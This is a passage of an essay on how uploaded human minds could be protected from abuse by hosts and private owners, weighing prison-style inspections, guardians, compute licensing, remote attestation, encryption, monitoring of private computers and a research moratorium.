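Inspections of uploaded minds could be modeled on prison inspections. In 2002 the UN General Assembly adopted the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT), and more than 90 countries have joined. Each must set up an independent national body to visit places of detention regularly, and must also admit a UN subcommittee of 25 experts. The visitors can come without a complaint, choose which places to see and whom to interview, and talk to detainees without guards present.

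Much of this could apply to a hosting company. An inspector could pick an upload at random, talk to it over a channel the company could not monitor and ask to see how long it had been running. OPCAT covers private sites only if the state ordered the detention or accepts it, so a country would have to extend the inspectors' powers to ordinary hosts.

Surprise inspections would be harder than in a prison. A governor who hears that inspectors are at the gate can't hide 300 prisoners, but an operator could pause a mistreated upload, or replace it with a version from before the abuse, before the inspectors got inside. Inspectors would therefore need to preserve a record of everything running before they announced themselves. They could also compare the electricity bill with the number of uploads the operator declared. An operator that declared 1,000 but used enough power for 1,200 would have to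 explain the difference. This check wouldn't reveal one extra upload, because power use ordinarily varies by more than that.

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over three decades and found that monitoring visits helped prevent torture, but that practices at the start of detention made more difference, such as telling the family where someone was and letting a lawyer and a doctor in early. For uploads, this suggests a rule that the host must tell an independent guardian whenever it starts, copies or resets an instance. An inspector who arrived months later could then ask about each event.

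A guardian would represent the upload and could not be dismissed by the operator. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a modest start for AI systems generally. The largest AI organisations would each make an employee responsible for the interests of digital minds, perhaps as only part of a job. They want the role to become better funded and more independent over time, and government regulation to follow eventually. An employee would be a poor guardian for an upload that wanted to complain about the employer, but might notice careless treatment that nobody else was looking for.

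Guardians, like courts, would struggle to keep up with a fast upload. If the upload ran at 1,000 times normal speed, monthly calls would be 82 subjective years apart. A limit on speed would therefore protect the upload as much as the guardian's good intentions would. A guardian with hundreds of clients might need help from trusted uploads running at the same speed as the clients.

Bostrom and Shulman proposed a way to keep records, though for a different purpose. They want developers to permanently store the full state of the most advanced AI systems when an instance ends, so that someone could revive it later. If that is too expensive, developers should keep enough to reconstruct the final state exactly, namely the starting state, any random numbers and all the inputs. They think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's budget on this.

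A similar record for an upload would list what its senses received and what the operator changed. The human eye sends the brain something like ten megabits per second, so 20 megabits is a plausible guess for all the senses together. At that rate, a subjective year of input would fill about 80 terabytes, much less than the upload itself. A guardian could hold the record in encrypted form and open it only after a complaint. Because the record would contain everything the upload saw and heard, a leak would be a serious invasion of privacy. Anyone who also had the upload's starting state could use the record to run the same life again.

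A cooperative firm could let an upload leave or be switched off on request. The guardian would check that nobody had pressured the upload and that the old host had kept no running copy, and could order a pause before any deletion. All of these arrangements would also protect against an employee like Viktor, if they prevented any one person from exporting or starting a mind alone.

### A firm that wants to hide something

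A hostile firm might show inspectors a well-run building and keep its other uploads somewhere else. Even governments that have agreed to OPCAT inspections can obstruct them. In October 2022 the UN subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia because New South Wales and Queensland had kept it out of some facilities, and later ended the visit.

Licensing large computers would make a second site harder to build. Few companies make advanced chips, and running thousands of these chips in one building takes a lot of electricity and cooling. A government could require anyone who bought or rented enough chips to register them and accept inspections. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for computing clusters used to train AI.

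That threshold would have been far too high for this purpose. The 3,300 chips needed to hold one upload in fast memory would together peak at about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a firm could run 13 such machines in one place without reporting them. A threshold low enough to catch a single upload would also catch many universities and ordinary businesses, and the firm could still avoid it by renting small amounts of computing from many suppliers and running the upload slowly.

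Licensing lets a government know where the computers are, but not what they are doing. Some chips can help it find out through a process called remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When a program starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. An inspector somewhere else can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If the firm has changed even one character of the program, the fingerprints will not match.

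The approved program would have to restrict what an operator can do to the upload, because the same emulator could simulate a garden or a torture chamber. It could limit pain signals and how fast the upload runs, record every reset, and give the upload a way to contact its guardian. Those limits would be difficult to write, because a rule against strong pain signals, for example, would not stop an operator from telling an upload that its daughter had died.

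The chip's owner can also attack it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed they could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems by tapping the connection to the computer's memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could make a machine appear to be running approved software when it was not. The attack requires physical access, which a hosting firm has.

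Attestation would work better if the upload's file could not run without it. A guardian could hold the file's decryption key and release it only to a chip that proved it was running the approved program. The chip might need new permission every 24 subjective hours and pause the upload if none came, so a firm that expelled its inspectors could not keep running its uploads for long. Several guardians could each hold part of the key, so that three out of five had to agree and bribing one would not be enough.

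This arrangement would give the guardian real power over the operator, and it would fail safely in most cases, since a paused upload feels nothing. But a network failure could make the upload miss weeks of its family's lives, and a government that controlled the guardians could pause every upload at once. If a firm broke into one chip and copied the decrypted mind, the protection would fail permanently, because the copy could run without permission.

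An upload run under homomorphic encryption would be unreadable to the host. The host could not interrogate it, show it a chosen scene or find a memory to edit, although whoever held the key could. The host could still pause the upload, delete it or run the same hour of its experience repeatedly, without knowing whether that hour was happy or dreadful.

Encryption would protect an abuser just as well if the firm itself held the key. Bostrom and Shulman accept that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Homomorphic encryption currently makes calculations thousands of times slower, or more, so neither use is practical yet. A 10,000-fold slowdown would raise the computing power needed to run a spiking-neuron model from 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations per second.

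### A private person offline

Almost nothing on this list would work against someone who had an unlocked mind file and a computer in his basement. An inspector would not know where to go. The upload could not call a guardian, and nobody would notice that the records were missing. A slow machine might use no more electricity than a few heaters, so its power use might not reveal it either.

Police catch people who commit hidden crimes at home because offenders make traceable purchases, boast, trade material with others who are later arrested, or live with someone who becomes suspicious. Laws against possessing an unlicensed mind file would let police act without proving what the owner had done with it. These methods would catch some abusers and deter others. But decades of policing have not eliminated online crime, and there is no reason to expect policing to eliminate this kind either.

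Some people would prefer to build the defence into the upload, by letting it switch off its own senses or erase itself, so that the worst a captor could do was delete it. Its makers would have to hide how this worked, because a captor could study the software and test copies of it indefinitely. The defence would therefore be more useful against a thief with little time than against a sadist willing to keep trying.

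A file that nobody could copy would protect an upload even better, but anyone who can read ordinary digital data can copy it. The nearest practical substitute is to lock the file to particular chips. This protects the upload from a private person only as long as every host, employee and manufacturer who handles the file keeps it locked.

### Monitoring every computer

Bostrom and Shulman argue that because digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated", society may need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold them, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home.

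The comparison has some force, since few people think privacy gives parents a right to hurt a child where nobody can see. But child protection services usually enter a home because a teacher, doctor or neighbour has raised a concern. Monitoring all computers would be more like putting a camera in every bedroom, and computers hold people's letters, medical records and political plans.

Bostrom and Shulman imagine reducing the intrusion by using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a private computer and report only whether it had found a crime. It would then erase its memory of everything else, which a human inspector couldn't do. Its source code might be public so that all sides could check how it worked.

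The computer's owner would need proof that the inspector running on his machine was the published version, and the inspector would need proof that the owner was not showing it false data. Both proofs would depend on attestation, which has the weaknesses already described. The inspector also could not read encrypted data without the key. If the inspector were conscious, society would be creating a mind, making it look for torture and resetting it after every visit, which is uncomfortably similar to the abuse that inspections are meant to prevent. A simpler program that could recognise an emulation without being conscious would be preferable, if someone could write one.

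People have already resisted a much narrower form of monitoring. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on customers' phones against known images of child abuse before the photographs went to its cloud storage. Security researchers and civil liberties groups warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. The method would have been less useful for uploads, because a running mind changes constantly and its file would stop matching a fingerprint taken earlier almost at once.

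Uploads would have their own reasons to object to searches, since searching the computer an upload lives on means searching her mind. Bostrom and Shulman go furthest, suggesting that regulators may need to monitor the private thoughts of AI systems powerful enough to create and abuse other minds inside their own. A government with that ability could use it against anyone whose thoughts it disliked.

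If the computing estimate is right, governments can postpone this choice for a while. As long as running an upload at normal speed takes thousands of advanced chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and leave phones and laptops alone. They would miss slow abuse on small machines, but that seems acceptable while each machine could produce only a few subjective hours a year. If computing prices fall far enough, inspectors will miss more and more abuse this way. Governments will then have to accept some undetected abuse or search private homes on a scale that most democracies would refuse.

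### A moratorium

In 2021 Metzinger proposed preventing the danger altogether with a worldwide ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that the evolution of animals with complex nervous systems filled the world with suffering, and that conscious machines could cause a second "explosion" of suffering that might be larger and impossible to undo. Since nobody has a good theory of consciousness or of suffering, he wants researchers to develop these theories before they take the risk.

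Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own.
3. Some of those states are bad for it.
4. It cannot recognise these states as products of its own processing, so it cannot distance itself from them.

If engineers could reliably leave out any one of these four conditions, they could build machines that never suffered. That may be possible for a newly designed AI system, but it would not help uploads much. A faithful copy of a person, if it is conscious at all, will meet all four conditions because the person did. Removing one would remove much of what the person wanted to preserve, so the choice for uploads is closer to whether to run the mind at all.

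Critics point out that Metzinger says little about how the ban would work or exactly which research it would cover. A ban on anything that might lead to consciousness could stop a great deal of AI research and neuroscience, and the laboratories affected have money and influence. Having served on an EU expert group on AI, Metzinger is pessimistic about politicians. He thinks scientists will have to find a solution themselves, but they can't enforce a global ban without governments.

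A second objection to a moratorium is that it would delay or prevent the very good lives that conscious machines might have. Someone who believes that happy lives should come into existence as soon as possible will count that as a large loss, but someone who cares more about preventing misery will not, since a person who never exists misses nothing. Uploads complicate this because some of the people waiting for the technology already exist. A woman dying in 2045 who wants to be scanned would have a strong complaint against a ban that ended in 2050, although preserving her brain might allow her to be scanned later.

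Unlike Metzinger, the experts who considered organoids preferred to watch the research and act later, because they saw no evidence of sentience yet and worried about losing treatments. This works if they can still act once there is evidence. A laboratory can destroy an organoid or stop growing new ones, but no regulator can withdraw a mind file after a thousand people have downloaded it.

A narrower moratorium would fit uploads better than Metzinger's. Governments could allow research on flies, mice and small samples of human tissue, but forbid anyone to turn a scan of an entire human brain into a running program. They could enforce this while mapping a human brain still cost about $100 billion, because nobody could hide a project of that size. The ban would protect an upload even from the man in the basement, since he would have no file to run. It would become much harder to enforce once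 a small laboratory could afford the scan, so governments would need locked files, guardians and inspectors in place before then.
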